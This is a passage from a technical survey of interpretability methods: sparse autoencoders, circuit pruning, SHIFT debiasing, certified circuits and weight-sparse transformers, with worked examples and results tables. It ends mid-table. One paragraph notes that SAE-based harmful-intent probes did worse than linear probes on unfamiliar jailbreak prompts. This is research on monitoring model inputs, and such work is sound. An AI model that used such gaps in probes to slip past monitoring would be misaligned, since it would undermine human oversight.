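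The gap also depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which often follow from the text just before them, larger for closing brackets, and largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. A researcher who studied only the 16-dimensional version would underestimate how well this copying works in other languages.

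These models were small, and when only one head is simplified, the other heads can compensate. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps, but they did not test this.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Singular value decomposition describes every activation with the same few directions. A sparse autoencoder can use different directions from its dictionary for different inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out the steps for the two most common designs:

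1. The encoder computes a score for every feature. If x is the activation, the scores are z = W(x − c) + b. Each row of the matrix W belongs to one feature, c centres the activation, and b shifts the scores.
2. An activation rule turns scores into feature strengths, a. The ReLU rule sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. The Top-K rule keeps only the k highest scores, and sets any negative ones among them to zero.
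3. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions, each multiplied by its strength, to give the reconstruction x̂ = Da + d. The columns of D are the dictionary, and d is a constant.
4. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss. For the ReLU design, the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …), where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. Top-K needs only the first term, because its rule already limits how many features are active.

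Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a typical example from GPT-2 small. Each activation has 768 numbers, and the sparse autoencoder represents it with about 32 features from a dictionary of 16,384.

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The loss does not depend on the model's answers, so it penalises equally large errors equally, whether or not their direction affects the answer.

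### A rare direction that costs little to drop

Suppose that an activation has three perpendicular directions. The first holds a common cue, which is 3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the rest. The second holds a background detail, which is 0.2 or −0.2 and does not affect the answer. The third marks exceptions. It is 1 on 1% of inputs, all of which have a common cue of 3, and 0 on the others. The network answers "yes" if

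common cue − 4 × exception

is positive. On an exception, this is 3 − 4 = −1, so the answer is "no".

| Direction | Average squared error if dropped | Wrong answers if dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Common cue | 9 | About half |
| Background detail | 0.04 | None |
| Exception | 0.01 | 1% |

A low-rank method limited to two directions would keep the common cue and the background detail. Its average error would be 0.01 out of a total of 9.05, so it would preserve 99.9% of the activation by this measure. It would answer 99% of familiar inputs correctly but get every answer wrong on a test containing only exceptions. BERT's pruned subnetworks failed on HANS in much the same way.

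A sparse autoencoder might do better here. If it has a ReLU feature with activation a for a direction of strength s, the loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest when a = s − λ/2. The feature switches off if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the exception would stay on at a strength of 0.75, and the background detail would disappear. The penalty applies only when a feature is active, so a rare feature adds little to the total penalty.

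But the SAE first has to learn a feature for the exception. This would reduce the average loss by only about 0.006, because it improves the loss by 0.56 on just 1% of inputs. If the dictionary is too small to represent everything in the data, learning common or strong features reduces the loss more. Even if the dictionary contains the right feature, a large enough penalty would switch it off, as would a Top-K rule on inputs where k other features score higher.

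### Equal error can preserve different information

Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different information. The proof uses activations with two numbers. One reconstruction damages the first number, and the other damages the second by the same amount. A classifier that needs the first number works better with the reconstruction that damages the second.

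He therefore trained SAEs with an extra term in the loss. It compares the predictions of simple classifiers fitted to the original activations with those of classifiers fitted to the reconstructions. In a simplified version of the problem, where the only limit is the number of directions, dropping a direction costs

v² / (v + r)²

where v is the average squared value along the direction and r is a setting that discourages large classifier weights. For the three directions above, with r = 0.001, the costs are about 1.00, 0.95 and 0.83. The exception is now almost as expensive to drop as the common cue, instead of 900 times cheaper.

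The order has not changed, however, so a method that can keep only two directions would still drop the exception. Deshpande shows that this is true in general if every possible classification task counts equally. The order changes only if the researcher gives some tasks more weight. If the exception counted double, the penalty for dropping it would rise to about 1.65 and the method would keep it, but the researcher would have to know in advance that the exception mattered.

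Tests on artificial data supported this. When Deshpande gave extra weight to a group of weak features, distortion fell by about a quarter on tasks involving them, including tasks he had not used in training. Those new tasks were combinations of the features he had chosen to protect, so the result does not show that the method protects features nobody thought to protect.

In GPT-2 small, with all tasks weighted equally, the extra term reduced the average distortion by 10.6 to 11.4% over three pairs of training runs, without increasing the reconstruction error. About two thirds of randomly chosen tasks clearly benefited, but 9 to 10% got clearly worse.

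SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can also learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. They measured reconstruction by how well the language model predicted the next token using the SAE's output. By this measure, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were only slightly worse than those trained on 500 million. But in one SAE design for the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

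The choice of data also mattered. When Ghosh and colleagues selected varied activations instead of a random sample, reconstruction got worse, but another language model could describe the resulting features more accurately in 79% of comparisons. Neither result shows which SAE would work best on unfamiliar inputs, but together they make it risky to treat one SAE's features as the definitive list of what a network uses, even when its reconstructions are good.

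### Running a model on the reconstruction

The most direct test of what an SAE discards is to give the network the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues did this in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They tried three versions of the reconstruction with each of two CLIP models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the range over the three versions.

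| Dataset | Smaller-patch model, original | Reconstruction | Larger-patch model, original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64.0 | 63.4–66.8 | 61.1 | 58.0–62.7 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 55.1 | 51.4–53.3 | 51.8 | 47.5–49.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.1 | 53.0–58.8 | 56.6 | 30.6–39.5 |

The reconstruction error contained useful information about birds and the objects in Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, classification was more accurate with the best reconstructions than with the original activations, so discarding part of the activation sometimes helped.

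Chatzoudis and colleagues got better results when they kept the original activation and added a small change computed from its active features, which raised accuracy on all three datasets by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points. They show algebraically that the change mostly exaggerates how the image differs from the average one. It also adds a scaled-down copy of the reconstruction error, but the original activation still contains the information that the SAE missed.

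Deshpande ran GPT-2 small on reconstructions from his two kinds of SAE, both trained on web text. On web text, the new kind kept the model's next-word probabilities slightly closer to the original than the standard kind did. On the indirect-object task, however, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower with the new kind than with the standard kind, a difference that an average over web text would have hidden.

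### Probes on new inputs

Researchers often use SAE features to detect something in a model's activations, such as whether a user has harmful intentions. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, but a probe can use SAE features in place of those numbers. In theory, this should help on new inputs, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

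Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they found the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the original activations. As a practitioner might, they picked the best method for each task on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. With mislabelled data, the SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

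Eight of the tasks had test data that differed systematically from the training data. Three used another language, three changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of language-understanding tests. On these eight tasks, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the full activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for why the SAE probes did poorly when the inputs changed. The probes might have used features that only coincided with the right answer in training, or relevant features that stopped working on the new inputs. They took three tasks on which the SAE probes did poorly and had language models describe the top eight features for each task and rank them by relevance. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the highest-ranked feature responded to mentions of living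 rooms and the lowest-ranked to materials for scientific experiments.

Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the probe's AUC on new inputs by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for a language-understanding task. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. So irrelevant features explain part of the failure on these two tasks. On the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

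Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when detecting harmful intent in chatbot prompts. SAE probes did worse than linear probes on the original activations. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes that quotes their post, the new inputs were jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) of kinds absent from the training data. The team then lowered the priority of basic SAE research, citing this result and parallel work. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

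These comparisons left the language models unchanged, so they show only that SAE features were a less reliable basis for a classifier than the activations they came from. The SAE discards the reconstruction error and the probe then discards all but a few of the features, and either step could be responsible. On ordinary test data, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes did better with more features, and with SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once. The second finding suggests that the SAE itself loses some useful information. A post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for other tasks.

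### Image features that sometimes did better

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that SAE features improve generalisation. They trained SAEs on the final activations of three image models, using ImageNet photographs. They trained one linear classifier on all the SAE features and another on the original activations. The shifted test sets contained new photographs (V2), pencil sketches, photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers (A), and artistic pictures such as paintings and cartoons (R). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

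| | ImageNet | V2 | Sketches | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet with SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

With the SAE, DINOv2's features did better on three of the four shifted sets, gaining 3.6 points on the hard photographs. But they lost 8.8 points on artistic pictures, which made the average over the four sets 0.9 points lower than without the SAE. Across the whole table, SAE features did better in five of the 12 shifted comparisons. Sparse features can therefore help on some new inputs, but these results don't support a general claim that SAEs improve generalisation.

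The pattern has no simple explanation. The SAEs were trained only on photographs, but that alone does not explain why DINOv2's features improved on sketches and got worse on art. Olson and colleagues attribute ResNet's losses to the model itself, which was trained only on ImageNet and so had less general activations.

Their setup differs from those in the language-model studies in ways that favour the SAE. The classifier could use every feature, rather than a selected few, and it was trained on over a million labelled images. There were also eight times as many features as original activations, which gave the linear classifier more inputs. The larger number of features probably doesn't explain the gains by itself, because an SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did about as well as the original activations. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers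 that used the original activations.

### Sparsity, dictionary or encoder

An SAE can fail because a few features are not enough to describe the activation, its dictionary contains the wrong directions, or its encoder picks the wrong features from a good dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* by using artificial data whose true features they knew.

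Each artificial activation was a sum of a few active concepts, y = Wz. The columns of W are the concepts' directions and z holds their strengths, most of which are zero. There were more concepts than dimensions, a situation called superposition, so the directions had to overlap. Certain combinations of concepts never appeared in training. For example, concept 1 might always occur with concept 2 in training but with concept 3 in the test. A classifier that had learned to use concept 2 as a sign of concept 1 would fail.

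Overlap is a problem because the encoder computes each score in a single step. Suppose the directions for concepts 1 and 3 each have length 1 and their dot product, w₁ · w₃, is 0.5. If both concepts have strength 1, y = w₁ + w₃. A simple encoder that scores concept 1 by taking y · w₁ gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is too high. The encoder could learn weights that correct for this pair, but when there are more concepts than dimensions, no fixed set of weights corrects for every combination. Training favours weights that suit the combinations in the data.

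Older methods of sparse coding avoid a trained encoder. For each new activation, they look for the strengths h that minimise

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

These methods start from zero and improve the solution in small steps. In the example, strengths of 1.5 for both concepts would produce a reconstruction that is too large, so these methods would reduce them towards 1. They compute each answer from the activation and the dictionary, without relying on which concepts usually occur together.

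When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave this method the true dictionary, a classifier based on its output was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. Sparsity therefore did not cause the SAEs' failure on this data.

They then gave the same method a dictionary that an SAE had learned. It performed about as well as the SAE's own encoder, because the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong. This experiment suggests that the dictionary is the main cause of SAEs' poor results on new inputs, although they blame the encoder in their introduction.

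When sparse coding isn't given the true dictionary, it also has to learn one. With up to 500 concepts, it learned one good enough to reach 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, its dictionary was poor too, and it was less accurate than the probe. In a test with 100 concepts, the average correlation between the recovered concepts and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of examples increased to 1,000. SAEs did not improve in the same way. So sparse coding succeeds where SAEs fail when it has the right dictionary or few enough concepts to learn one, but language models probably represent far more than 500 concepts.

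Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested sparse coding on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, using eight text-classification tasks. Sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for an SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe. The test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary language. It is therefore still unknown whether sparse coding would handle new combinations better in a real model.

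The artificial data were also sparse by design, so the experiment could not reveal cases where sparsity itself is the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe one such case, rank interference, in which a Top-K SAE switches off a feature with a positive score because k other features score higher. If k is 2 and a new input combines three known concepts, the SAE drops the weakest from its description, even if the encoder scored all three correctly and the dictionary is perfect.

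Their geometric theory identifies another limit that applies even when an SAE separates a concept perfectly on known data. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose an activation is a single number, examples of a concept lie between 2 and 3, and all other known examples lie between 0 and 1. A feature that switches on above 1.5 separates them without error, but it also switches on at 50, where there are no known examples. We can't tell from the known data whether an input at 50 is an instance of the concept or something new.

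Requiring an input to activate several features at once can enclose a concept more tightly. But the enclosed region can't have a hole or a dent, because each feature's boundary is flat. A group of features that covers a ring-shaped concept must therefore also accept any other inputs in the middle of the ring. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding more features doesn't remove this limit. Their positive results show that suitable features exist for some concepts, but not that training will find them.

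## Cases where removing components helps

Removing components can improve a network's answers to new inputs if those components carry a spurious cue. Pruning helped networks trained on wrong labels, for example, though mainly by limiting what they could memorise during retraining. Ordinary circuit discovery is unlikely to remove a spurious cue, because the cue usually improves the average score on the discovery set.

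Suppose a network classifies photographs as boats or cars by adding two signals. The object's shape always adds 1 to the margin in favour of the right answer. The background adds 1 if it matches the object (water for boats, road for cars) and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answer.

| Photographs used in the search | Loss with both signals | Loss with shape alone |
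|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 99.5% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Background matches in 50% | 0.41 | 0.31 |

A search using the photographs in the top row keeps the background signal unless the penalty per component is above 0.18, while a search using those in the bottom row discards it even with no penalty.

Researchers who have successfully removed spurious cues used information beyond a component's average effect on one set of familiar inputs. They relied on human judgement, inputs where the cue fails, or agreement between repeated searches.

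### Features that people judge irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, a method that relies on human judgement. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so profession or gender would predict the labels equally well.

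They found the 67 sparse autoencoder features that most affected the classifier's accuracy on this data. For each one, they looked at the text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability it changed most. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set them to zero.

SHIFT removes most of the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, whereas ordinary circuit analysis keeps the circuit and removes the rest. A circuit of all 67 features would probably have relied on gender too, because the search had selected the gender features as important.

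The table gives accuracy in per cent on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Gender" is how often the answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
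|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| After ablation | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and c the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Profession accuracy is (a + c)/2. The gender score is (a + 1 − c)/2, because the answer that matches gender is the correct profession in the first pair of groups and the wrong one in the second.

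The ablation raised accuracy on the unfamiliar groups by 60 points but lowered it on the familiar ones by about seven. A search that required the same answers as the original classifier on the familiar groups would have rejected this ablation. Retraining on the same biased data then raised accuracy on both without restoring much reliance on gender, presumably because the gender features were no longer available.

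Marks and colleagues also used the balanced test labels to select the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Profession accuracy was the same as with human judgement, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. Selecting 55 neurons in the same way gave a profession accuracy of 75.5%. Selecting neurons by human judgement was impractical because almost none were interpretable.

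Removing BERT's shortcut heads failed to make it more robust because other heads depended on their output. The gender features in this classifier seem to have been easier to separate from the useful ones, although the seven-point loss suggests that some of the 55 features also helped identify professions.

The experiment used one small model and two professions. The researchers who judged the features had also created the gender bias, so they knew what to look for. SHIFT doesn't require that knowledge in principle, but this test doesn't show how well people would recognise a cue they weren't expecting.

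### Searching with inputs that break the cue

In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits, most of which had a colour that matched the digit. The full network scored about 58% on digits in random colours. They then froze its weights and used randomly coloured digits to learn which weights to keep. The resulting subnetwork did better than the full network on other randomly coloured digits.

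They conclude that a biased network can contain an unbiased subnetwork. But the search used a version of the test data, and a mask over individual weights can create an ability that the network never learned. *Debiasing surgeon* (2024), a later study of when such subnetworks can be extracted, reports that other researchers have shown it is possible in principle to select, before any training, subnetworks that avoid biased features.

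Zhang and colleagues propose a practical method that needs no test data. It trains the full network, searches for a sparse subnetwork, and retrains that subnetwork from the original starting weights. They report better results on several tasks with shifted inputs. Because the remaining weights are retrained, the gains don't show that removing components from a finished network would help.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, argue that a search on strongly biased data tends to keep spurious weights. In their mathematical example, one feature always gives the right label and D others each match it with probability p. A search sets the probability π of keeping each weight. Their upper bound on the training error gets smaller as

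π₀ + (2p − 1)(α₁π₁ + α₂π₂ + … + α_Dπ_D)

gets larger. Here π₀ belongs to the reliable feature, and each α is the size of a spurious weight relative to the reliable one. If p is above one half, keeping spurious weights improves the bound. On test data with p equal to one half, 2p − 1 is zero, and keeping them no longer improves it.

This result concerns a bound, so it doesn't prove that every search will keep the spurious weights. In the example, the reliable feature alone makes no errors on either dataset, and a perfect search for the smallest error-free classifier would select only that feature. But in practice, searches usually minimise a loss that rewards confidence, so a spurious cue can lower the training loss even when the network would get the right answer without it, as in the example of boats and cars.

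Park and colleagues therefore make training examples that contradict the cue count for more when the main search learns its mask. To find these examples without extra labels, they train another network in a way that exaggerates the bias, and treat the examples it gets wrong as probable exceptions. In datasets where 99.5% of the images followed the spurious pattern, the method reached 93.4% accuracy on coloured digits and 35.9% on corrupted photographs, compared with 86.7% and 27.9% for the next-best debiasing method. This comparison with other methods doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing weights.

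*Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)*, by Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian, describes a training method that encourages a network to keep only features it reuses across several sources of data. The sources must differ in which cues work, because the method does not push the network to drop a cue that works in all of them.

### Keeping what repeated searches agree on

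Certified Circuits, the method of Anani and colleagues, looks for consistency within a single discovery set. For each class of image, they start with 50 photographs. They make 1,000 random subsamples, deleting each photograph with probability 0.6, so that about 20 remain in each. They run an ordinary circuit search on every subsample and estimate p, the probability that the search selects a given component. The decision depends on a threshold, τ:

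- If p is above τ, the component is "certified in".
- If 1 − p is above τ, the component is "certified out".
- Otherwise, the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

With τ = 0.95, a component needs to appear in more than 95% of the searches, with some allowance for sampling error. The "certified radius" is the number of photographs that someone can add, delete or replace without reversing a certified decision. If d is the probability of deleting each photograph, the radius is

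r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d

rounded down. For τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r is 1.

Replacing one photograph does not change the result in the 60% of subsamples that would have left it out. It can affect only the other 40%, so a component selected in more than 95% of subsamples will still be selected in more than 55%. After two replacements, only 0.6² = 36% of subsamples are sure to be unaffected, and the guaranteed share falls to 31%, which is no longer a majority.

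Anani and colleagues' proof shows that a majority of searches would still select the component. This is weaker than the guarantee they describe, that the circuit stays the same. The share of searches selecting the component could fall from 96% to 60%, for example, and the method would then abstain and leave it out.

The main image results are for ResNet-101, an image classifier. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image, and circuit size is the share of the network's channels that the circuit keeps.

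| Test images | Accuracy: full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size: ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 70% | 42% |
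| ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 70% | 42% |

The ImageNet test used the same photographs as the search, so it does not measure performance on new images. For every test set, Anani and colleagues reported the circuit size that scored best on that set, which gives both kinds of circuit an unfair advantage over the full network.

### Accuracy on only one class

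A more serious problem is that Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class and then averaged the accuracies over the classes. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would therefore score 100%.

Removing components can make a network better at labelling one class by making it worse at recognising another. Suppose the full network gives a photograph of a crocodile a score of 8 for "crocodile" and 9 for "log", because the skin looks like bark. If the circuit leaves out channels that support "log", the "log" score might fall to 3, and the circuit would correctly answer "crocodile". On a photograph of a real log, the full network might give 4 to "crocodile" and 10 to "log". If the circuit lowers the "log" score to 3 here too, it wrongly answers "crocodile".

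The ImageNet-O result suggests this kind of bias. The objects in those photographs don't belong to any of the network's classes, so no answer can be right. The score presumably counts how often a circuit gives the class the dataset assigns to the image. The certified circuits scored 98% and the full network 81%, which looks more like a stronger tendency to give one answer than better recognition.

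The size of the gain also depended on how the underlying search ranked channels. On ImageNet-A, certified circuits scored 0.94 when the search used a gradient-based measure of relevance, but 0.36 when it used each channel's activation strength and 0.28 when it used the channel's rank. If the relevance measure favours channels that raise the score of the chosen class, that bias would explain the difference. In a vision transformer, the best scores of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points.

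Single-class circuits can outperform the full network even when they aren't selected for stability. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 classes in AlexNet, an older image classifier, by keeping the connections that contributed most to that class's output. The circuits' scores for how well they did the original job peaked at a median of 188% of the full network's, with 13.3% of connections remaining. The paper suggests that pathways for different classes inhibit one another in the full network. If so, removing the pathways that inhibit a class would raise its score whether or not they carried spurious cues.

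There is some direct evidence that certification also removes spurious cues. In the circuit for "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons the method abstained on responded to hands and wrists. The certified circuits also did better than circuits that kept every component selected in more than half of the same searches, so the strict threshold has an effect beyond averaging. But that comparison used the same one-class accuracy, and a stricter threshold could also increase the bias.

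A better control would be to run each circuit on images of other classes and count how often it wrongly assigns them to its own class. Suppose a circuit labels 95% of crocodile images correctly but also gives that label to 40% of other images. Its average accuracy across the two groups is (95% + 60%)/2 = 77.5%. A full network that recognises 78% of crocodile images and almost never gives the label to anything else averages about 89%. Another test would be to combine all the circuits into one classifier that chooses the class whose circuit gives the highest score.

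This objection applies less to the language experiments because the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt. Anani and colleagues made the indirect-object task harder by adding distracting clauses that were absent from the discovery set. GPT-2 small scored 79%, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%, with about 30% of the connections. This is better evidence that removing components can help on shifted inputs. However, the result comes from 100 prompts, and the researchers used the test results to choose the best of nine settings. On the other two tasks, the full model already scored 98% and 100%, which left little room for improvement.

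Selecting for stability also discards components that handle rare cases. Suppose the search selects a component only when the subsample contains a particular kind of photograph. If only one of the 50 photographs is of that kind, the component appears in at most 40% of searches, so the method cannot certify it. With five, the maximum is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), and it takes six, or 12% of the discovery set, to pass the 95% threshold. The rule therefore removes these components along with accidental cues from a few photographs, but it keeps a spurious cue that is present in nearly every example, as gender was in the biographies.

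### A circuit that works on longer problems

Removing components can also leave performance on difficult new inputs largely intact without improving it. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers on problems that list links such as "A is B" and ask which of two names can be reached from a starting name by following a chain of links. The training problems needed three to six links, or "hops", and the hardest tests needed seven to twelve.

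One of the models computes six internal vectors, each from the one before, and has to answer from these vectors alone. This is a form of "latent reasoning", because the intermediate steps are not written out as words. The model did well on the longer problems, while versions that answered directly or wrote out their steps did much worse.

Starting with the model's 16 attention heads and four feed-forward layers, Cheng and Zhang removed one component at a time by replacing its output with an average. They removed a component only if the remaining circuit still chose the same answer as the full model at least 90% of the time and closely matched its preference between the two names. Eight components remained. On 7- to 12-hop problems held out from pruning, this circuit agreed with the full model 90.9% of the time. Agreement was 55.8% for a circuit of eight random components and 52.7% when only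 the selected eight were removed, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The pruning data included long problems. The replacement averages came from pairs of problems built on 512 eight-hop graphs. Cheng and Zhang describe the test set as "other" 7- to 12-hop problems, so the examples that guided the pruning were apparently long too, although the paper does not fully specify them. The circuit search therefore probably did not have to generalise from short problems to long ones, as the full model had.

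The 90.9% measures the circuit's agreement with the model, not its accuracy, so the circuit could be up to 9.1 points more or less accurate than the model. The "eight of 20" figure applies only to the updates between the internal vectors, and all 20 components worked normally while the model read the problem and gave its answer.

Even so, there is good evidence that the circuit captures how the model searches. Cheng and Zhang replaced an internal vector with one from a matching problem that had the opposite answer. This increased the share of switched answers by up to 69.9 percentage points in the full model and 63.9 in the circuit. One attention head seems to look up the next links, and a feed-forward layer helps update the set of names reached so far. For longer chains, the model mostly reuses the same components, which may be why so few are enough.

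The models that answered directly relied partly on a shortcut, the number of links pointing to each candidate. Pruning one of these models on short problems could easily produce a circuit for the shortcut. The latent-reasoning model still needs to be tested by choosing its circuit using only three- to six-hop problems and then running that circuit on longer ones.

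## Networks trained to have small circuits

The methods covered so far remove parts of a finished network. Researchers can also train a network to have small circuits from the start, so that it doesn't need pruning afterwards to make it sparse. Such a network may predict text less well than an ordinary one, or need much more computation to train. If it fails on unusual inputs, it may never have learned an ability that an ordinary network would have, but it hasn't lost one through pruning. Researchers still mask parts of the network to isolate a circuit, so the circuit can still be an inaccurate description of how the network works.

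### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, zeroing all but the largest weights at every step. They lowered the number of nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to train a network with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections per neuron. This limit discourages spreading one concept over many neurons, because doing so uses up connections.

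To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. They pruned the model by learning a mask over individual neurons and channels (single positions in the lists of numbers that layers pass to one another). For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They also rescaled each circuit's output scores because pruned models were often badly calibrated, but they say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

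The circuits were sufficient, since they reached the target loss with everything else fixed at its average value. They were also necessary, since ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not fully replace it.

The main comparison was between a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, so they predicted code from the training source equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's, and the gap was similar at every target loss.

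Mean ablation made these circuits more complete than resample ablation would have. In the set-or-string task, the two prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value from the other prompt, would leave the name intact, so the search would miss the parts that copy it. However, the circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, in which an omitted component can take any value it has on the training data. Drori's 2026 post on sparse models is titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

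### What sparsity costs

In networks of the same total size, allowing fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider network also has more possible places for its connections, so the benefit of width need not come from averaging out noise. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger, so circuit size can change even when the architecture and sparsity stay the same.

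Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Another obstacle is the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing, much of which is due to hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Calculations with scattered non-zero weights cannot use the faster units efficiently. Gao and colleagues expect that better software would help but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

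The sparse and dense models' losses on individual tokens were also about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. This suggests that sparsity did not greatly change the pattern of mistakes on familiar code, but it does not show how the two kinds of model compare on inputs that differ from the training data.

### Counting brackets

One of the 20 tasks is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. Gao and colleagues worked out the method that one sparse model uses:

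1. The model marks every opening bracket in the text so far.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends equally to all earlier tokens, so it computes the average of these marks. It writes the result to one channel, which serves as an estimate of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is high enough, the model answers "]]".

An average is a poor substitute for a count, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

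| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
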